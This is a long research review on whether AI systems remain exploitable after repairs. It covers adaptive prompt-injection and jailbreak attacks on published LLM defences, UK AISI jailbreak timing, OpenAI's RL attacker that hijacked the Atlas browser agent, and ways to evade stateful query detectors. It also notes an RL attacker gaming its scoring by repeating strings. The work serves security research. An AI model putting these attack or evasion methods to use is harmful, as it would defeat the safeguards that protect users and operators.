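For other defences, the researchers trained the attacker by reinforcement learning and gave it the description of the defence from the developers' own paper. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker failed at first, then improved suddenly after a few attempts had partly worked, much as the cyclic adversary did against KataGo. Against StruQ, it learned to cheat the scoring by repeating a string many times, which made the victim more likely to echo it. This earned a high score but revealed little about the defence, so the researchers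 checked the successful attacks by hand.

### People against the same defences

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants wrote prompt injections against ten models and five defences. They could watch what the agent did, but the organisers didn't tell them whether a defence was running.

The participants and the search program attacked the same system in 29 scenarios. In each one, at least one participant succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The participants did better partly because up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the program had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

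Most individual submissions failed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 250 attempts on average against MELON instead of nine, which could matter if the operator blocks accounts after a few suspicious messages. But these rates are a poor measure of a defence, because they depend on which people took part and how hard those people tried. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against PromptGuard and only 9.3% without it, though the filter seems unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack.

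### What an attacker with ample computation can show

Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences with attacks that could adapt to each one. They assumed an attacker with a large amount of computation, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Their results are therefore better evidence about whether models remain exploitable after a repair than about how easy they are to exploit.

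Each repair faced only one round of attack, and the developers had no chance to respond. Some of the repairs were also weaker than those in Go. According to Nasr and colleagues, the models with training-based defences were trained on fixed or weak attacks. In image recognition, the only training method that has produced meaningful robustness generates new attacks against the model throughout training, and even that robustness is limited to the kinds of attack used.

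The query counts suggest that many of these attacks need little computation beyond what it took to train the model that wrote them, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all combinations of model and defence, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, excluding scenarios where the search failed. In Go, Tseng and colleagues counted the training of every network that an adversary started from. Counting the same way here would add the computation used to train Gemini. An attacker can rent such a model for a small fee, however, so an attack costs little money even if that computation is large.

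The study also left out defences in which the agent chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted text. An injected instruction then can't add a new action, and the attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. But such an agent can't do tasks where the next step depends on what it reads. For tasks it can do, this approach protects better than any of the 12 defences, and it doesn't require a model that can resist malicious text.

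### How robustness changes with model size and training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) varied the compute used for attack and defence to find out how the amount needed for each grows. They used ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

They turned most of these models into classifiers, so an attack clearly succeeded if it changed a right answer into a wrong one. The six classification tasks were recognising spam, judging whether a film review is positive, picking the more helpful of two replies, picking the more harmless of two replies, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. A seventh task tested whether Qwen models would refuse harmful requests. The attacks added a short string of text to the input. The strongest attack used the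 model's gradients to choose the string, so it needed access to the weights.

Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on word lengths, model size made no difference. This fits FAR.AI's warning that systems may not become robust just by growing more capable.

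Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training to make the classifiers more robust. In each round they generated 200 new attacks against the current model, added them to a growing pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each example required more.

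The attacks and the adversarial training both used a tiny fraction of the computation needed for pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the pretraining computation succeeded about half the time. For the largest Pythia model, that is about 2 × 10^16 operations, or about 20 seconds on a modern data-centre chip. Adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation reduced the same attack's success rate to less than 10%.

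The repair worked less well the more a new attack differed from those in training. The classifiers had trained on attack strings at the end of the input, and they also resisted such strings when a different, weaker method chose them. When the attacker put the string nine-tenths of the way through the text, the larger models kept most of their resistance, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or not at all. No model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. KataGo's repairs were similarly limited, blocking familiar rings but missing others.

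### Why a slope below 1 favours the attacker

For each model size, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation the defender has used for adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line on the plot means that

A = c · D^s

where A is the attacker's computation, D is the defender's, c is a constant and s is the slope of the line. If s is 1, doubling the defender's computation doubles what the attacker needs. In every model they studied, s was less than 1.

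They don't give a single value for the exponent, so this example uses 0.5. If the defender uses 100 times as much computation, the attacker needs only 10 times as much (100^0.5) to keep a 2% success rate. If both sides use 100 times as much, the attacker has ten times what it needs for that rate and will succeed more often.

A slope below 1 is still a partial success for the defender, because the attacker needs more computation after each repair. Under the strongest form of the persistence claim, that amount would stay flat. The slope also compares how fast each side's computation grows, not how much each side uses. The defender's figure covers one course of training that protects every input, while the attacker's is for a single input. If attacking one input takes 100 units of computation and 2% of attacks succeed, each success takes about 5,000 units. An attacker who wants many successes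 has to repeat that computation for each one, unless one string works on many inputs. Howe and colleagues optimised a separate string for each input.

They think the defence could eventually gain the advantage because the lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a model ten times as large needs ten times as much computation for its adversarial training and 20 times as much to attack. Moving to the larger model then increases the attacker's computation by a larger factor than the defender's, even though further adversarial training on either model increases the defender's by a larger factor. If this continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more computation than defending it.

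That forecast extends a trend well beyond the models that produced it, which are very small by current standards. Part of the trend also arises because each step of an attack takes more computation when the victim is larger. Before adversarial training, attacks on Qwen models of different sizes succeeded after similar numbers of steps. The comparison leaves out the computation used to pretrain the larger model, and the slopes were worse for the defender when the attacker put the string in a new position. However, the defender's method was inefficient, and Howe and colleagues suggest that latent adversarial training, which Tseng and colleagues also proposed for Go, might improve the slope.

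### Whether longer reasoning protects a model

More search during play made KataGo harder to beat. The rough equivalent for language models is to let a reasoning model write out more intermediate steps before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this protects two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them on the attacks.

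In one set of tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42 or give one more than the right answer. In another task, the model looked up a fact on a web page that contained misleading instructions. For a given strength of attack, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. The attackers included a language model that could try up to 25 times and learn from its failures, so this result doesn't depend only on fixed attacks.

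When the attacker wanted help with something harmful, longer reasoning substantially improved resistance to a fixed collection of known jailbreaks. It made little difference against a language model that reworded each request until answering no longer clearly broke the rules, for example by removing any sign of bad intent. Zaremba and colleagues conclude that the rules were ambiguous and that the target model had not failed to follow them. That seems right, but a developer who wanted to keep the information from the attacker has still failed to do so.

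More reasoning also helped less against human attackers. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the number did not rise steadily in between. When the researchers took attacks that had worked at one level and tried them at the others, 36% succeeded at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Zaremba and colleagues also found that an attacker could try to make the model reason less, though an operator could watch for unusually short reasoning.

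Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text). With longer reasoning, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and the share of attempts to extract a secret that it resisted rose from about 60% to 80%. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed. These results broadly agree with OpenAI's, but Wu and colleagues used fixed sets of attacks, a kind of test that Nasr and colleagues found misleading.

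Wu and colleagues also point out that the benefit depends on hiding the reasoning from the attacker. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something forbidden, then a chain of L tokens does so with probability at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 10,000, that chance is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the experiments, longer reasoning made forbidden material more likely to appear somewhere in the chain. One 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to prompt injection, measured on the reasoning alone, fell from about 90% to below 20%. For prompt injection, this matters less than it seems, because the attacker usually wants to control the final answer or action. But a secret has leaked if it appears in visible reasoning, even if the final answer omits it.

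Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the model can use tools while it reasons. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they could call tools mid-reasoning. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, one model's resistance to making unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87%. The models had no real tools, so the size of the effect in working agents is uncertain.

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that more computation helps a model follow its instructions only if the model can still make sense of the attacked input, which depends on whether it trained on anything similar. This would explain why more computation helps in some cases and not others. If the proposal is right, extra computation should protect robust models more than fragile ones.

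They tested this mainly on models that read images, using attacks that alter the pixels. The three related models had received no, light, or heavy adversarial training. The researchers added an instruction to resist the attack and repeated it up to five times, as a crude way of making the model do more computation. When the attacker could make large changes to the image, the average number of steps it needed to succeed rose from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model with no adversarial training and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the heavily trained one. When the attacker could make only smaller changes, the lightly trained model benefited too.

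A test that used written reasoning instead of a repeated instruction gave similar results. On 200 attacked images, reasoning raised the accuracy of the three models by 6.5, 9.5 and 11 percentage points, in order of increasing adversarial training. The differences between these gains are small for so few images. A model with 90 billion parameters improved by only half a point, so size didn't substitute for adversarial training. A 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained much more from longer reasoning after the researchers had made its image-reading component robust.

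If McDonald and colleagues are right, longer reasoning adds to the protection a model gained in training but can't replace it. That would fit the difference between the injected arithmetic problems, which resemble ordinary text, and the altered images, which are unlike anything most models were trained on. None of these three studies tested a model released after 2025, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

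### Repairs written by AI agents

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested newer language models as attackers and repairers of ordinary software. It used five programs with security flaws, including real flaws that the software's owners had not yet fixed and that had no public solution. In repeated contests between agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one agent tried to repair the program and another then tried to break it. The attacker could read the repair, and the defender could see the attacker's earlier exploits.

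In 117 rounds, the defender submitted a change to the code before the attacker responded, and the attacker won 115 of those rounds. In one round that the researchers examined closely, a test confirmed that the repair had stopped the original exploit. The attacker then read the new code, and a later test showed a successful attack.

In that round the attacker clearly got around a repair, but that may not be true of most of its 115 wins. The attacker also won a round if the repaired program failed to build or no longer worked properly, and the researchers examined only five rounds in detail. In a separate test of single repairs by seven AI systems, the average scores on three of the five programs were 0, 0 and 0.083 out of 1. Those three programs account for 47 of the attacker's wins, and many of those rounds may never have had a working repair to defeat.

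The rounds are not independent either, because the agents carried the same software and memory of earlier play from one round to the next. The attacks targeted ordinary code, in which a competent programmer can often remove a flaw completely. The contests therefore measure how well these agents repair software and are only indirect evidence about whether developers can repair a learned model.

In the same study, Heldt and colleagues report a measurement that is less affected by failed repairs. They collected 524 intervals in which a defender had stopped the original exploit and the researchers had tested at least one other. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of them, or 18%. In some of these intervals the defender's work was unfinished, which would make the figure too high as an estimate for final repairs. It could also be too low, because an untried exploit might have worked in some of the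 other 432.

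## Observation of systems in public use

Researchers who attack a program in a laboratory count every attempt, including the failures, but almost nobody does this once a system is on sale or online. Players post the games they win and usually don't report their losses. Developers also change their products over time, so people who report different results may have tested different versions. Public use can still show whether ordinary opponents find exploits, and in a few cases somebody kept a full record of wins and losses.

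### Two Go champions in the summer of 2026

In August 2026 Ke Jie, who has won eight major Go titles, said on a livestream that people can now beat the strongest programs by playing as if they were stupid. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user's post on a Chinese news portal, reports his explanation. He said that researchers had set very weak programs against strong ones, and that people then found they could do the same. By his account, the person plays chaotic moves, and the program follows along and gradually wears itself out, which can work even when the program is given nine extra stones. He also said that he would have beaten AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated him in 2017, if he had known about the method then. That claim can't be tested because DeepMind retired AlphaGo after the match.

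Ke's remarks suggest that top professionals now take the weakness for granted, but they add little independent evidence. He was apparently describing the research on adversarial policies, and nine stones is the advantage Kellin Pelrine gave a top program when he beat it with the cyclic attack. The post includes no game records, program versions or win rates. "Chaotic" is also a poor description of the cyclic attack, which depends on patiently building a ring.

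A month earlier, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had beaten KataGo 2–1 in Seoul. Shin won differently, by playing well, with a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points in each game. KataGo opened the second game with a long and intricate standard sequence, which Shin followed for more than 50 moves without a mistake, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. At move 102 he cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two and went on to win by 4.5 points. In the third game he concentrated on territory and won by 11.5 points, The Korea Times reported.

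Shin's winning margins in the second and third games were both smaller than his head start. By that rough measure, KataGo outplayed him by about 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third, although a player who is ahead will often give up points for safety. Shin, the best player in the world, lost a game even with a head start, which the cyclic attack does not need.

Shin did think he had noticed a weakness, saying that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. This is plausible, because a program that expects perfect replies has no reason to set traps for a human who might fall into them. But failing to exploit an opponent in this way would not mean that KataGo can itself be exploited.

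Shin apparently didn't use the ring attack, but one match is too little evidence to conclude that it no longer works. He had reason to try it, since he had studied KataGo for months and stood to earn 50 million won (about $35,000) for each win. However, he may have thought the trick unsporting, or not practised it. Neither newspaper identifies the network that played. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo could weigh about 26,000 variations within its 20-second limit, which is less search than the May 2024 network used in some of its losses to a retrained adversary.

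### OpenAI Five against the public

The best record of a released system facing people who were trying to break it comes from Dota 2, a computer game in which two teams of five each defend a base and try to destroy the other's. OpenAI's first Dota 2 program played only one-on-one. In 2017, visitors to an event played more than 1,000 games against it, trying to win by any means they could. OpenAI sorted the successful exploits into three types. In one, the player led a growing crowd of computer-controlled soldiers around the map until one of the bot's defensive towers fell. In another, the player bought items that made them faster at the start. OpenAI reported that only the third type took a lot of skill.

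Its successor, OpenAI Five, controlled a whole team and beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days. Before the release, OpenAI said it had known the one-on-one bot would be exploitable but did not know how exploitable OpenAI Five was. Irpan (2019) expected that, with so many teams playing, one would eventually win.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI's program. Twenty-nine of them won a total of 42 games, or 0.6%. In 3,140 games the human team quit before the end, which OpenAI counted as a win for its program. Excluding those games raises the human win rate to 1.0%, but that figure is too high, since teams mostly quit when they were losing.

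Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten of the 42 games OpenAI Five lost. According to ONE Esports, the team won them in a row with a single strategy. Its players avoided large group battles and attacked buildings along separate paths. They escaped by turning invisible, which OpenAI Five handled badly, and when OpenAI Five's central building was exposed, they destroyed it before the program reacted. The strategy suited OpenAI Five's habits, since Berner and colleagues write that it relied heavily on large group battles and that, early in training, it had fallen far behind when opponents avoided them.

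One team beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot ten times in a row, which luck can't explain. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives a win rate of 24% for the teams that won at least once. At that rate, a team would win a given ten games in a row less than once in a million tries. The team either had found a repeatable exploit or was far stronger than the rest. An exploit seems more likely, because the world champions had just lost twice to the same program. Nobody reported how the team did against ordinary strong opponents, which would settle the question. The other 28 winning teams won 32 games between them, so most of them won only once.

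WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off learning during the event. The public therefore faced a frozen policy, and players shared the weaknesses they found on Reddit and Discord. But they could play against it only in live games of about 45 minutes. Even if all 7,257 games had lasted that long, they would total about 230 days of play. In training, OpenAI Five played about 180 years of games a day, so it played that much in about five minutes.

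Players therefore needed very few games to find the exploit. But the comparison makes the attackers look more efficient than they were, because they already had years of experience with Dota 2. The 115 players who beat the program had an average rating of 6,500, which is very high. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that afflict hand-programmed bots. The record mostly supports him, since it contains nothing like a robot winning by lying on the ground. He also acknowledged that the scripted parts of the program were a weakness that more training wouldn't change, so some of what players exploited may not have been learned behaviour. The trial ended after four days, too soon to see how many other teams would copy the winning strategy.

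A high win rate against an agent trained with far more computation is not enough to identify a successful attack. In a later experiment, OpenAI trained a new version of OpenAI Five, called Rerun, from scratch in the final form of the game, with about 20% of the computation that OpenAI Five had used. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, but it had learned by ordinary self-play and was simply the better player.

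### Why AlphaStar's losses reveal less

The final version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, played 90 ranked games against people on the public servers in 2019. It won 25 of 30 with one of the game's three factions and 18 of 30 with each of the other two, according to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Its opponents therefore won 32% of the games, more than fifty times the rate at which people beat OpenAI Five.

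This is nevertheless weaker evidence that AlphaStar was exploitable. The game's matchmaking system chose the opponents, and at AlphaStar's rating they were often professionals, who could win through ordinary skill without exploiting a particular flaw. AlphaStar also played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't prepare for it or choose to play it again. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

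Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that after 50 games, players noticed three accounts that had all played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind then began switching accounts regularly to keep the trial blind. Dave Churchill, a researcher who was not involved, thought AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen, but the trial didn't give anyone a fair chance to test this.

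Less formal matches suggest what might have happened without the anonymity. TechSpot's *A human player finally beat DeepMind's AlphaStar AI at StarCraft II* reports that in January 2019 the professional player MaNa beat a newer version of AlphaStar in a live broadcast by recognising and exploiting a weakness. Another StarCraft program, described in *TStarBots* (2018), lost consistently once a human opponent had worked out its favourite opening. Both accounts describe single successes, with no count of how many people tried and failed.

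### How long experts take to defeat safeguards

For language models, the closest thing to a public record comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from the leading companies. Its testers act as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they have found one for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

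The effort needed to defeat a leading system has risen sharply in at least one comparison. The Institute tested two such systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the first and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

The factor of 40 partly reflects the difference between copying an attack and inventing one. The first system had a weakness that was already public, so the ten minutes were spent looking it up and applying it. For the second, the testers had to develop a new jailbreak. Once somebody publishes that jailbreak, the next attacker may again need only minutes, until the developer blocks it. Still, the old attacks were evidently no longer enough, which is the aim of repairing a system.

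Two systems are also too few to establish a trend. Nothing in the Institute's findings justifies a forecast that the effort will keep growing fortyfold every six months. At that rate, the next system would take an expert about seven working weeks and the one after that more than five years. The Institute doesn't name the two systems, which may come from different companies, and it chose the comparison from one of the most heavily defended kinds of misuse. It reports much less progress on other kinds.

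Resistance to jailbreaks also varies widely between companies at any one time. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies said that his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some providers and about five hours for those from others. He attributed improvements mainly to developers' effort rather than model capability.

The Institute's data from a large public contest fit that account. In its Agent Security Challenge, members of the public attacked AI agents, and the Institute compared how often selected attacks succeeded with how well each model answered a standard set of difficult science questions. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Howe and colleagues had found something similar in much smaller models. But the comparison used a selection of attacks rather than an attacker who adapts to each model, so it provides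 little evidence about which model would resist a determined attacker longest.

These tests are good evidence for the cheapness claim. Even seven hours of an expert's time costs almost nothing compared with training a leading model, although that leaves out the years the expert spent learning the skill. The tests also count against the strongest version of the persistence claim, because attacks on the best-defended companies' models now take longer, though they took very little time at first. An outsider would probably need longer than the Institute's testers did. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer, and its testers may not have had to worry about losing their accounts, since it works with the companies.

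### A developer that attacks its own product

Prompt injection is harder to observe from outside, because a victim may never learn that a web page or email contained hidden instructions. In the "agent mode" of OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, a language model reads pages, clicks and types for the user. OpenAI's first-hand account, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train another language model to attack this agent.

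The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI says the resulting attacks could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Some of the strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports.

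OpenAI then trained the agent against the new attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and sent the updated model to all Atlas users. This is close to the alternating attack and repair that Tseng and colleagues tried in Go, but it was done on a product in daily use. OpenAI is willing to fund the search for attacks, which took most of the computation in Go. It expects to search better than outsiders because it knows the defences and can read the agent's private reasoning. The football experiments by Casper and colleagues give this some support.

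OpenAI's account confirms that a product its developer had been defending since before launch still contained a class of undiscovered exploits. It doesn't show whether the repair made the next class harder to find. OpenAI publishes no success rates for the original attacks or for a new attacker trained against the updated model. It says it is discovering new attack strategies before they appear in the wild, but outsiders can't verify this. It would be useful to know how much computation a newly trained attacker needs to succeed against each successive version. OpenAI presumably has such figures, since it says it continuously trains the agent against its best attacker.

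### Official positions on prompt injection

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It hopes to make attacks steadily more difficult and expensive. Fortune (2025) reported the statement alongside a warning from Brave, a competing browser maker, that all AI-powered browsers are open to such attacks. In the same month, according to Tech Digest, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

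These are expert judgements rather than measurements, and the speakers have a stake in the matter. A company that calls a problem permanent lowers expectations of its own product, and Brave has reason to publicise its rivals' flaws. But OpenAI's admission is more credible because it is awkward for a company that wants people to trust its browser with their email.

"Never fully solved" is also a modest claim, since it would be true even if only one attack in a million worked. It leaves open whether attackers will be able to afford the search, and OpenAI is betting that their costs will rise. According to Tech Digest, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to plan for successful attacks and concentrate on limiting the damage.

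## Whether continued learning or limited access protects a deployed system

Most of the experiments gave the attacker a frozen victim, unlimited queries and retries without penalty. An operator can take away any of these advantages without fixing the model's errors. If continued learning or limited access protects a deployed system, one that starts with the same weights as the frozen victim should be much harder to exploit.

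### A player that learns from its losses

The frozen rock-paper-scissors player loses 0.1 points a round to someone who always plays paper. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) describes a player that would soon stop losing. It uses a version of Hedge, an earlier algorithm by Freund and Schapire. Hedge gives every action a starting weight of 1 and picks each action with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it calculates the loss ℓ, from 0 to 1, that each action would have caused, and multiplies that action's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where η sets how fast the player learns.

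In rock-paper-scissors, the loss is 0 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 1 for a defeat. After a hundred rounds against an opponent who always plays paper, Hedge with η = 0.03 plays scissors about 79% of the time and rock about 4%.

For *N* actions and *T* rounds, *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (2024) gives this bound on the player's regret for any single action:

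regret ≤ ln *N*/η + η*T*/8

If η is small, the player is slow to drop bad actions and ln *N*/η is large, while if η is large, the player overreacts to recent results and η*T*/8 is large. Choosing η to minimize the sum of these two terms gives a bound of √(*T* ln *N*/2).

For three actions and 10,000 rounds, that comes to 74. The gap between winning and losing a round is two points, so the bound is 148 points, or about 0.015 points per round.

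In a zero-sum game, a limit on regret also limits exploitation. Against any sequence of opponent gestures, at least one gesture, played every round, would have broken even or better. Hedge's expected loss over the 10,000 rounds is therefore at most 148 points, while the frozen player loses 1,000 to its best response. Freund and Schapire's guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the player's exact probabilities before every round, as long as the random choice itself stays secret.

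This clearly supports the deployment claim in a very small game. However, learning helps only a player who doesn't start with the equilibrium strategy, which loses nothing even when frozen.

### Why the guarantee doesn't extend to Go

Hedge can handle many strategies because its bound grows only with the logarithm of their number. But Go has around 10^170 decision points, and even two choices at each would make 2^(10^170) complete policies. Hedge would need to play about 10^170 games before the bound ruled out losing every one of them.

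Fewer games are needed if we count only the policies that a particular network can represent. A network with 100 million 32-bit parameters has at most 2^(3.2 billion) settings, so Hedge would need about four billion games. It would still have to store a weight for every setting, which no computer could do.

A developer could instead run Hedge on a thousand trained networks. After about 8,600 games, Hedge's win rate would be within two percentage points of the best network's. But if all thousand networks evaluate rings incorrectly, even the best one loses to the cyclic attack.

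Even this calculation assumes that the player can find out how every network would have done in each game. A rock-paper-scissors player can work out what another gesture would have scored, but a Go program gets only the result of the game it played, because the game doesn't reveal how the opponent would have answered different moves. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, point out that with such limited feedback, regret grows with the square root of the number of policies, and they call the situation "hopeless" for large classes. Ignoring constants, the thousand networks would then need about 2.5 million games instead of 8,600.

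Kosoy and Pathak study a way around this. Their learner assumes only a partial description of its environment and lets an adversary choose the rest. Its regret is how much worse it does than a player who knows the true description but not the adversary's choices. They found an efficient algorithm for a family of problems with a linear structure, which Go doesn't have. The algorithm's regret grows roughly as √*T* over *T* rounds. They also proved that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for them and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

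In practice, a Go program that kept learning would retrain its network, with no useful bound on regret. It might still become hard to exploit, but only experiments could show that. The repair experiments in Go didn't test this, because they kept the victim frozen during each attack.

### Profiting from a learner's habits

Low regret also may not protect a learner outside zero-sum games, where an opponent's gain need not be the learner's loss. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) compare how much an informed opponent can earn against a no-regret learner with the game's Stackelberg value, the most the opponent could earn by announcing a fixed strategy and letting the other player respond as well as possible.

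Against any learner with low regret, the opponent can earn at least about the Stackelberg value. In a zero-sum game it can't earn more than that in the long run, nor can it if the learner has only two actions. With three actions, it sometimes can. In a version of Deng and colleagues' example, each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's:

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
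|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is zero. The opponent earns points only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if the opponent announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the opponent loses two points a round.

Suppose, however, that the learner always plays the action with the best record so far, as Hedge approximately does. The opponent plays Top for 500 rounds, and the learner settles on Left. The opponent then switches to Bottom. Left's record falls to zero after about 50 rounds, while Middle is still far behind because of its 500 early losses. The learner therefore plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds, and the opponent earns about 900 points.

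The learner ends with a total of about zero. No single action would have earned more over the thousand rounds, so it has no regret. But it would have earned 450 points more by playing Middle every time it played Right. Swap regret measures how much a learner would have gained from such substitutions, and Deng and colleagues prove that a learner with low swap regret limits the opponent to the Stackelberg value. Some algorithms achieve low swap regret, so this weakness can be fixed in small games.

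The example is artificial, but the same thing can happen in trade. Deng and colleagues cite an earlier result by Braverman and others, in which a seller designs auctions that earn more from a learning buyer than the best single auction would. Finding the best plan against a learner may be infeasible, since *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that the general problem is computationally hard. That gives the learner little protection, because an opponent can profit from a plan as simple as switching once from Top to Bottom.

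### Opponents who choose the training data

A system that keeps learning after deployment gets some of its training data from its opponents, who can try to mislead it. In a zero-sum game, Hedge's bound holds even if they do. An opponent can play rock for a hundred rounds to teach the system to play paper and then switch to scissors, but it loses points while playing rock, and its total winnings stay within the bound.

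This protection disappears when the attacker loses nothing by misleading the learner, as in the 500 rounds of Top, or when the learner has no regret bound. For example, a fraud detector might learn from transactions that customers don't dispute. A thief could make many small payments that nobody notices until the detector accepted the pattern, and then make larger ones. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries similarly steered human volunteers by exploiting their learning.

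Learning can also damage a system's ordinary performance. After Gleave and colleagues retrained their simulated runner against only an adversary, it could no longer play well against the ordinary blocker. An attacker who could trigger such retraining in a public system could make the system worse for its other users.

A developer can test each update before releasing it, which catches some of this damage. But the system then stays the same between updates, which gives attackers time to exploit it.

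### Detecting repeated probing

An operator can still make a frozen model harder to study. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) tests this on an image classifier that outsiders can query but not download. To find a slight change that makes the classifier mislabel an image, an attacker usually has to send thousands of nearly identical versions, which ordinary users rarely do.

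Chen and colleagues' detector converts each image into a list of 256 numbers, with similar lists for images that look alike. It compares each new query with the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account. If the average distance falls below a threshold, the operator closes the account. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of a stream of ordinary images.

They then attacked the classifier themselves, including with methods that disguise each query to evade the detector. The number of detections is roughly the number of accounts an attacker would need to produce one successful image.

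| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating how small changes affect the label | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Following the boundary between two labels | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Estimating changes, with altered brightness | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| Estimating changes, with a disguise learned by a neural network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Training a local imitation of the classifier (any wrong label counts) | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

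The best disguise cut the number of detections to 97, so an attacker would still need many accounts for one image. An attacker could avoid detection altogether by sending enough unrelated images to push the suspicious ones out of the detector's memory. Chen and colleagues calculated that, at Google's prices at the time, this would raise the cost of a successful image 75-fold, from $20 to about $1,500. Storing the last 10,000 queries would cost the operator less than a tenth of a cent per user a month, but it would not make the classifier itself any harder to fool.

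Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that this advantage was smaller than it looked. They used the detectors' rejections to learn which queries would pass, and raised the attack success rate against the best recent detectors from almost 0% to almost 100%. They also note that fake accounts are cheap, which makes closing an attacker's account a weak penalty.

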